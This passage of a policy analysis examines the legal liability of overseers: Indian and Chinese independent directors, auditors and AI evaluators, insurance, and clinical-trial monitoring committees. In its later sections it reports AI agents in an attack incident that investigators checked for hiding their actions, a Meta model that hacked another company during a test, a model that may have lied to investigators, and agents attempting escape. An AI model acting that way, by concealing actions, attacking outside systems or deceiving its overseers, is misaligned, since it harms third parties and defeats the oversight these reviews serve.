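India's Companies Act of 2013 made independent directors personally liable for corporate wrongdoing if they knew about it and consented to it, or if they "had not acted diligently". Previously, the main company statute had held only the people who ran the business liable. The new law also banned companies from indemnifying independent directors for wrongdoing. Few Indian companies had insurance for their directors, and regulations capped directors' pay, so companies couldn't easily compensate them for the extra risk.

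Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen studied companies on India's National Stock Exchange from April 2009 to March 2016. The share of independent directors who left each year rose from 10.2% to 13.9% around the reform. Most of the increase came from directors who resigned before their terms ended. Turnover among inside directors, whose liability hadn't changed, did not rise significantly.

More directors left companies that faced a high risk of lawsuits or regulatory action, were difficult to monitor or paid poorly. After the reform, directors also became more likely to give up all their independent directorships and less likely to accept new ones.

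The law made expert directors more likely to leave, but also directors who often missed meetings. Investors reacted badly when companies replaced their directors, and Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen estimated that this lowered company value by 1.16%.

Average attendance at board meetings can rise without any director changing their habits if poor attenders leave. If 80 directors attend 90% of meetings and another 20 attend only 40%, average attendance is 80%. If those 20 resign and their replacements attend 90% of meetings, the average rises to 90%. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen found that attendance also improved among incumbent directors, which suggests that the law did change some people's behaviour. But attending meetings is a small part of a director's job, and attendance figures don't show whether directors ask questions once they are there.

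The main weakness of the study is that India changed several other rules at about the same time. Companies had to appoint at least one woman to the board and review independent directors' performance every year. Advisers to shareholders had also begun to recommend votes against more directors. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen obtained a law firm's list of the reforms, tested whether they explained the departures, and concluded that they did not. But the new liability applied to every listed company, so the study had no comparison group of similar independent directors who were exempt.

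Indian directors had already left boards without a change in the law. In 2009, a huge accounting fraud came to light at the technology company Satyam. Chakrabarti and Subramanian (2012), in *Deterrence for Independent Directors and Corporate Boards*, found that independent directors then resigned in large numbers because they thought the job had become riskier. Both their share of board seats and their quality fell. Two years later, the government issued a circular to reassure independent directors that they were not liable for a company's violations of the main company statute.

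AI companies could probably prevent some resignations by paying directors well and insuring them. But losing experts might hurt AI companies more than it hurt Indian companies, because few people both understand how to contain AI agents and have no ties to a company that builds them.

### The Kangmei judgment

Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a large Chinese maker of traditional medicines, overstated its cash by 88.6 billion yuan between 2016 and 2018. Its auditor of 19 years falsified records of its own visits and accepted bank documents that Kangmei had forged. On 12 November 2021, a court in Guangzhou ordered the company to pay about 2.46 billion yuan ($385 million) to more than 50,000 investors. It was China's first class action under a new procedure in which a government-affiliated organisation represents every eligible investor who doesn't opt out.

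The court also held five independent directors liable, although it did not find that they had planned the fraud. They worked part-time, and four of them were university professors. Kangmei paid each of them around 10,000 yuan ($1,570) a month (Mak and Loo, 2021). All five had signed at least one of the false reports. The court made three of them liable for up to 10% of the investors' losses, or 246 million yuan, which is about 2,000 years of a director's pay. The other two, who had signed only the 2018 half-year report, were liable for up to 5%, or 123 million yuan.

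The five directors did not necessarily have to pay these amounts. Kangmei, its former chairman, several other executives and the auditor were liable for the whole loss, and Mak and Loo explain that the independent directors would pay only if there was a shortfall. New investors put 6.5 billion yuan into Kangmei during its bankruptcy reorganisation. But other Chinese directors could see that a court was willing to impose a ruinous judgment for carelessness in a part-time job.

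China's Supreme People's Court soon gave such directors more protection. Under rules it issued in January 2022, a person is at fault for a company's false statement only if they acted intentionally or seriously breached their duty of care. The rules list ways in which an independent director can prove that they were not at fault:

- They sought help from accountants, lawyers or other professionals on a subject outside their own expertise and still could not find the problem.
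- They discovered the false statement before it became public, promptly objected and supervised its correction, or reported it in writing to the stock exchange or regulator.
- They gave a reservation or objection with specific reasons, and did not then vote for the document.
- The company prevented them from doing their job, and they promptly reported this in writing to the exchange or regulator.

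A director can also offer other evidence of diligence. These rules reward directors who look for problems by reducing their liability. A statute could give members of an AI safety committee a similar defence if they hired an outside expert, objected to a launch or told a regulator that managers had withheld test results.

The rules came about ten weeks after the judgment. *Outside Director Liability: A Policy Analysis* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) argues that market and political forces tend to restore directors' protection when something threatens it. Delaware's legislature had similarly protected American directors a year after Van Gorkom.

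### Resignations and dissent after Kangmei

In the week after the judgment, outside directors resigned from about a dozen listed companies, according to Caixin's *Kangmei Verdict Spurs Wave of Independent Directors to Quit* (2021). Mak and Loo put the number at 20 or more by late November, but noted that most companies gave personal reasons for the resignations. Some companies no longer had enough independent directors to meet the legal minimum of one-third of the board. Liao reported in *Outside Directors of Chinese Firms Are Getting Hard to Find* (2021) that replacements were becoming scarce.

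Li and colleagues compared resignations in the month after the judgment with those in the same period a year earlier. They separated voluntary resignations from those the rules required, for example because a director had served for six years. They also compared how independent directors voted between 15 November and 31 March.

| What independent directors did | 2020–21 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned because the rules required it | 11 | 18 |
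| Resigned for other reasons | 43 | 64 |
| Voted against a proposal | 7 | 31 |
| Said they could not form an opinion | 0 | 29 |
| Abstained | 7 | 9 |
| Stated a reservation or objection | 4 | 7 |

The 64 voluntary resignations were a small share of the country's independent directors, since Li and colleagues analysed more than 3,000 companies. Voluntary resignations rose by 49%, but compulsory ones, which the judgment can hardly have caused, rose by 64%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that something else, such as growth in the number of listed companies, may explain part of the increase.

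Li and colleagues found that directors were more likely to resign voluntarily from companies with recent penalties or weak internal controls. Compulsory resignations did not follow this pattern. These findings are consistent with directors avoiding risk, but directors might leave troubled companies in any year.

Directors' opposition to management grew much more than resignations did. The categories of dissent in the table add up to 18 in the first period and 76 in the second. Directors dissented more often at companies with recent violations or weak controls, where they would have more reason to object.

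The judgment may not be the only cause of the change. The Supreme People's Court's rules took effect halfway through the second period and gave a defence to directors who formally stated that they couldn't reach an opinion. Directors made no such statements in the first period and 29 in the second. Some may have investigated more carefully and found that they lacked the facts, while others may have made the statement only because it would protect them.

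Resignations can also remove the people most willing to object. Li and colleagues cite research by Chu Jian and Fang Junxiong, who found that after regulators penalised some companies, independent directors who actively dissented tended to leave other companies that had broken no rules. In a separate study, however, Chu and Fang found that when regulators punished a company, independent directors at law-abiding companies in the same region and industry received higher pay, attended more meetings and voted against more proposals.

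China changed the job itself in 2023, when the China Securities Regulatory Commission issued rules that require independent directors to make up a majority of each listed company's audit committee and to spend at least 15 days a year working at the company. In July 2026, the China Association for Public Companies claimed in a bulletin that directors had become more active and professional since the reform. The association had picked 27 directors' reports as good examples, so the bulletin is weak evidence of how a typical director behaves.

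More duties may not help directors who lack the power to carry them out. Miao (2026), in *公司法下的董事二元义务厘清与责任限制*, argues that Chinese directors' main difficulty is their inability to resist a controlling shareholder effectively, and that stricter liability alone won't fix this. An independent member of an AI safety committee would have the same problem if the founder controlled enough votes to remove anyone who delayed a launch.

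### When a colleague is punished

The best evidence that liability can change how the same people behave comes from Chinese directors who saw a colleague punished. Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to publish how each director votes and why an independent director dissents. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers 878,193 proposals and 19,209 independent directors at 3,728 listed companies between 2004 and 2019.

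Suppose directors A and B serve on one board, and A and C serve on another. Regulators penalise B for negligence at a third company, where neither A nor C is a director. Ding and colleagues compared how A's and C's voting changed on the board they shared. Any new problem at the company A and C both served would affect both directors, so it couldn't easily explain why only A became more critical.

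After a colleague was penalized, directors became 0.46 to 0.52 percentage points more likely to dissent on any given proposal. The average dissent rate was 0.27%, so in 10,000 votes a director would normally dissent 27 times, and a colleague's penalty would add about 50 more. The effect lasted at least five years. It was larger after severe penalties, at riskier companies, and when the two directors had the same professional background or gender.

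The study followed the same individuals over time, so the change was in how they behaved rather than in who served. It didn't require a change in the law. A had always faced the risk of a penalty but apparently took it more seriously after seeing what happened to B.

Another possible explanation is that B's case taught A what regulators expected, as well as frightening A. Liu (2023), in *独立董事虚假陈述行政法律责任的归责原则及其改革*, notes that Chinese law makes diligence the main test of an independent director's liability for false statements but doesn't define it in detail, so its meaning has to come from past cases. If A did learn from B's case, an AI regulator might improve oversight by explaining clearly why it punished a negligent director, even if the penalty was small.

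More dissent doesn't always mean better supervision, since a nervous director can vote no to protect themselves. Ding and colleagues thought this motive unlikely because directors still dissented on fewer than 1% of proposals. Companies with at least one director in A's position also became less likely to receive a regulatory penalty themselves, with the chance falling by about 0.8 percentage points from a baseline of 1.82%. This result is less certain than the one about votes because it compares different companies instead of directors on the same board.

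Regulators imposed the penalties in the study, and a lawsuit might not have the same effect. Even a small fine could be costly to a director, because penalised directors' total pay fell by an estimated 58% and they held 52% fewer independent directorships.

### Insurance

Insurance for directors and officers should weaken the threat of damages, so directors who have it might be less careful. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen cite American studies in which greater protection for managers was associated with lower company value, more financial restatements and higher borrowing costs. But companies that expect trouble have more reason to buy insurance, so the insurance may not have caused the trouble. The studies also focused mainly on managers, who usually share a policy with outside directors.

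Luo, Wu and Wu (2023) found in *董事高管责任保险与独立董事辞职* that after the Kangmei judgment, Chinese independent directors were more likely to resign from companies with directors' and officers' liability insurance, although such insurance might be expected to discourage resignations. The link was stronger where the company's auditor was weaker and where directors had less information about the business. Insured companies' shares also performed worse than expected around the judgment.

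Luo and colleagues concluded that Chinese companies were buying insurance mainly to protect managers, and that directors saw it as a sign of danger. They used several statistical methods to allow for differences between insured and uninsured companies. Even so, a director may know about problems that led the company to buy insurance but don't appear in any database.

If insurance has that effect on AI boards, a generous policy won't be enough to keep a director who suspects managers are hiding test results. A separate policy that covers only outside directors might reassure such a director more, because managers could not use up its coverage on their own defence.

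### Reputation

Directors who never pay damages can still lose votes and board seats. In an American study cited by Li and colleagues, François Brochet and Suraj Srinivasan (2014) found that shareholders gave less support to independent directors whom investors had named as defendants. Investors presumably name the directors they already consider most to blame, so those directors might have lost votes even without a lawsuit. Other studies that Li and colleagues cite, including one by Eric Helland, found that class actions generally did not damage directors' reputations.

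The damage may also be confined to the company where the failure happened. After the American stock-option backdating scandal of 2006 and 2007, members of the boards' pay committees lost votes and seats at the companies involved, but had no similar losses on their other boards. An AI safety director with several other board seats might therefore have little to fear from a single failure.

Directors who object can also benefit through their reputations. Jiang, Wan and Zhao compared Chinese directors who voted on the same boards between 2004 and 2012. Directors with more at stake in their careers were more likely to dissent, and dissenters later received more board seats and faced a lower risk of regulatory sanctions. This doesn't prove that dissent caused their success, because capable directors may be both more willing to object and more attractive to other companies.

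Jiang and colleagues found that dissent improved companies mainly because shareholders, creditors and regulators reacted to it. These groups learn about dissent in China because companies there must publish it. The White House Accord doesn't require AI companies to publish how members of their safety committees vote, so a member who opposed a launch might get neither public credit nor outside support.

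## How working overseers limit their exposure

An auditor has its best chance to limit its liability when it negotiates its contract, before starting work. AI evaluators' contracts are hard to study because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), AI companies usually grant inside access on individually negotiated terms that the public rarely sees. Accountants' contracts are more standardized, and evaluators disclose some of their terms in their reports and policies.

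### Terms that shift risk

Accountants use an engagement letter to set the terms of an assignment, including what they will examine. If the letter sets a narrow scope, it can defeat an outsider's claim about a danger the auditor never agreed to look for. The White House Accord leaves AI companies and auditors free to agree on a narrow scope.

In the narrowest type of engagement, "agreed-upon procedures", the accountant performs specified steps and reports the results without giving an overall opinion. An AI auditor could run 500 escape tests and report that three succeeded, without saying whether the company's controls were adequate. Desai warned that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system.

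Auditors also ask managers to sign a letter confirming that they have handed over the relevant records and disclosed the problems they know about. If the managers lied, the auditor can use the letter in its defence. American standards don't let financial auditors substitute this letter for testing, but an AI evaluator may have no way to test some of what it is told.

Another common term restricts who may rely on the report. Accountants write "SOC 2" reports about a company's security and related controls for customers and others who know enough to interpret them, not for the general public. Desai described a new service that combines these reports with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A hospital outside the intended readership would find it harder to argue that it had reasonably relied on the report. But the restriction wouldn't necessarily stop an injured patient who argued that the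 AI company itself had relied on the report.

Because a contractual cap doesn't bind outsiders, indemnification can be worth much more than a cap to an AI auditor. If the hospital won $100 million from the auditor, the AI company would have to reimburse the auditor, assuming the same disaster hadn't bankrupted the company.

A reliable indemnity can also weaken an auditor's financial incentive to be careful. In the earlier economic example, the auditor had reason to do a thorough audit only if it stood to lose more than $20 million for each missed flaw. If the company agreed to pay everything above $5 million, the auditor would save money by doing the cheap audit.

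### Why regulators distrust indemnities

The SEC objects to clients indemnifying auditors for negligence because it considers the risk of paying damages a main reason auditors stay objective. In 2004, the SEC's accounting staff also objected to clients promising to cover only losses caused by managers' deliberate lies. Such a promise gives the auditor less reason to check whether managers are telling the truth, even though the managers are to blame for the losses.

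An indemnity also gives the auditor a financial interest in the client's survival. An auditor facing a $50 million claim loses its protection if the client goes bankrupt, so it might hesitate to issue a warning that would frighten investors.

Accountants have nevertheless sought protection where the rules allow it. The American professional body for accountants lets private clients indemnify auditors against managers' knowing misrepresentations. In 2006, American bank regulators reported that auditors were increasingly limiting their liability in engagement letters with banks, and warned banks that many of these terms were unsafe to accept.

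The SEC's policy applies to financial auditors, so it doesn't stop an AI company from indemnifying a safety auditor. California's independence rules might prevent this if a regulator decided that an indemnity was a financial interest likely to impair the auditor's judgment.

### What METR and Apollo disclose

METR and Apollo Research try to protect their independence in opposite ways. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) adds that it won't accept payment that depends on its findings, and that staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

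None of these commitments determines who would pay if an evaluation were careless. That question probably matters more to both organisations than it did a few years ago. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it may have enough money to be worth suing. Apollo said in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, which had provided its legal home, and becoming a public benefit corporation. The new company would normally be responsible for its own contracts and mistakes.

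METR hired lawyers to negotiate agreements for a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report, and the public received a joint report of more than 300 pages, according to the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026).

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) disclosed that METR had offered companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without METR announcing it. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced its decision to offer this. If the option did work this way, companies that disliked their results could have left, and readers might have got too favourable an impression of the industry.

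METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, to notify them rather than ask for approval. It also removed some supporting details without noting each removal, because it judged that the details didn't affect its conclusions about risk. That is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about what mattered.

An evaluator can also face claims for leaking what it learns. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how it sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to closely restricted within the organisation. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and later probed its public systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

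Evaluators can reduce the risk of misleading outsiders by correcting exaggerated accounts of their work. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had only piloted informal procedures with AI companies and did not yet have formal arrangements for evaluating their models. This correction makes it harder to claim later that METR vouched for a model's safety.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

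The investigation of the Hugging Face attack in summer 2026 shows how much an evaluator's conclusions can depend on the data a company supplies. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. A board that wanted to know whether a similar attack could happen again would have needed another review. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's account of the incident before publication, so they could not vouch for it.

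They began with about 80 transcripts of agent activity that OpenAI had selected, and later received about 200 more. They could request data but could not take it directly from OpenAI's systems, and they had no access to the main model involved. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

During their second visit, Wijk and colleagues tested whether they were missing anything important. In a random sample of 100 messages between agents, 15 concerned the attack. They could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

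The investigators' draft warned that they might have missed important events. OpenAI then invited them back and provided a much fuller set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to the agent that probably sent them.

A standard disclaimer about relying on information from OpenAI might have given the authors the same legal protection. But measuring the gap showed OpenAI what was missing and gave it a reason to supply more data. OpenAI was under public scrutiny and presumably wanted a credible report. A company under less pressure might have preferred to publish the weaker version.

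The final report still had serious limitations. One of the AI agents that analysed the transcripts initially missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. The authors used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered agents involved in the incident, and could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also lacked time to check some of its classifications carefully.

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The authors stated at the beginning of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Readers can therefore judge roughly how far to trust the findings, which would be difficult if the authors had only disclaimed all responsibility.

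Some of METR's work was less rushed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### When an evaluator may have caused the harm

Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, was accused of causing incidents during its own tests. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported that in 2026 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each linked incidents involving their models to Irregular's test environment. The article also reported that Irregular's website lists Google as a customer.

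In a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, and it blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". OpenAI also blamed an error in Irregular's setup. According to IBM, Irregular said that the Meta incident had not involved an escape from a secure test environment or a sophisticated attack. Irregular was playing down the technical seriousness of the incident, but its response doesn't by itself contradict Meta's account of who made the mistake.

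ITPro wrote that all the incidents revealed so far involved Irregular, but The Record treated the Hugging Face attack as separate. The difference matters for liability because OpenAI would struggle to blame Irregular for an attack that began in OpenAI's own test.

The company that Meta's model hacked could argue that Irregular's carelessness created a danger, rather than just failing to discover one. That makes causation easier to prove, because the hacked company may need to show only that a properly run test would not have harmed it. The victim of a missed flaw has to show that the AI company would have acted on a warning. Irregular could answer that the model did the damage and that its client chose to test that model.

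How Irregular and its clients divide the cost would depend on their contracts. Either side might have agreed to indemnify the other. They could also settle privately, so outsiders may never learn whether Irregular paid anything.

Liability for accidents gives evaluators a reason to isolate their tests properly. It could also make them avoid realistic tests of dangerous abilities, since an evaluator who only reads a company's documents can't release an agent by mistake. A legislature that wants realistic tests could require evaluators to meet specific containment standards and carry insurance.

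### Insurance that may not cover AI

An AI auditor would normally rely on professional liability insurance to cover mistakes in its work. These policies usually cover claims made during the policy period, even if the mistake happened earlier. An auditor that was fully insured when it completed an audit in 2026 could therefore have no cover when a victim sues in 2028, if its insurer excluded AI when it renewed the policy.

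Insurers have begun to write such exclusions. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced one for directors' and professional liability policies, broad enough to exclude claims arising from anyone's use or development of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business policies from January 2026.

An exclusion like Berkley's could remove almost everything an AI safety auditor's policy was meant to cover, whereas most companies would lose cover for only one kind of risk. A director of an AI company could face the same problem as the auditor if shareholders sued over an agent's escape. Directors' policies also usually exclude claims for physical injury, although they may still cover shareholders' losses.

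Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow the exclusions insurers have requested. They also recommend that frontier AI companies selling to governments carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit from greater demand for AI insurance.

The proposal would help people with claims against an AI company more than it would help the company's auditor, unless the policy also covered the auditor. Policy exclusions may also lead insurers to stop supervising auditors' methods, although an uninsured auditor with substantial assets might work more carefully if it stayed in the field.

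### Committees that monitor clinical trials

Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, whose job resembles that of an AI safety committee. Its doctors and statisticians review results while the trial is running. They usually have other jobs and may meet only a few times a year. They see which treatment appears to be helping or harming patients, information that the trial's sponsor and the doctors treating the patients generally don't have. The committee can recommend stopping the trial, but the sponsor usually makes the final decision.

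The US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance on data monitoring committees stresses their independence from sponsors and the confidentiality of interim results. In *Liability issues for data monitoring committee members*, DeMets and colleagues (2004) warned that members could be legally liable if patients sued, and that sponsors had given the problem too little attention. Some drug companies' contracts indemnified the company but not the committee. In government-funded trials, members typically signed no agreement.

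DeMets and colleagues proposed standard contract wording to indemnify committee members. They had experience with such committees, so they understood the problem but also had an interest in protecting people like themselves. Their paper shows that experienced members were worried, but it doesn't show that many candidates were refusing to serve. People served on committees for government trials even without written protection, perhaps because the work brought prestige or felt like a public duty.

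The SEC sees indemnification as a threat to independence, while DeMets and colleagues thought independent experts needed it. The difference makes sense because a large accounting firm earns substantial fees and can insure itself or charge more for risk, while a doctor who attends a few meetings for a modest payment can't sensibly risk losing a house.

METR's unpaid reviewers are closer to the doctor in this respect, and a commercial AI auditor is closer to the accounting firm. As a compromise, the company could pay an unpaid reviewer's legal costs and damages for honest mistakes, but not for ignoring a danger the reviewer had noticed. Negligence law would then give the reviewer much less reason to be careful, so this arrangement suits reviewers who have other reasons.

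Overseers of clinical trials also have clearer guidance. Before a trial begins, researchers can agree on how large a difference between two groups of patients should prompt them to consider stopping. An AI committee may receive a report that an agent tried to escape twice in 10,000 runs and have no agreed way to decide whether that is too many, a problem that indemnifying its members would not solve.

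### What overseers say and what they do

Surveys often find that overseers worry about liability. In Thomson Reuters' surveys of compliance staff at financial firms in 2015 and 2016, about 60% expected their personal liability to increase over the next year. Compliance officers resemble an AI company's internal safety team more than its board or outside auditor, but they too may be held responsible for problems other people caused.

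An overseer who expects more liability won't necessarily leave the job or do it differently. Someone asked whether they would refuse an assignment without indemnification also loses no fee by saying yes, and may hope that the answer will lead a company or legislature to offer more protection.

Surveys of serving overseers leave out candidates who turned down the job because they were worried about liability, so they can underestimate how much liability deters people. They can also overestimate it if the people who feel most strongly about liability are more likely to respond.

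The Indian and Chinese directors who resigned provide better evidence because they gave up pay and status by leaving. But even a resignation can have several causes, and a refusal may be about price. Suppose an evaluator would do an audit for $1 million with an indemnity but wants $1.3 million without one. In a survey, it might say that it would refuse unprotected work, when it would actually do the work for another $300,000.

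A company that hires many evaluators could learn more about the effects of an indemnity by offering one to a randomly chosen group and giving the rest an otherwise identical contract. It could then compare how many evaluators in each group accepted, what fee they asked for and how many planted flaws they found. Acceptance rates and fees would measure willingness to serve, and only the number of flaws found would be evidence of diligence.
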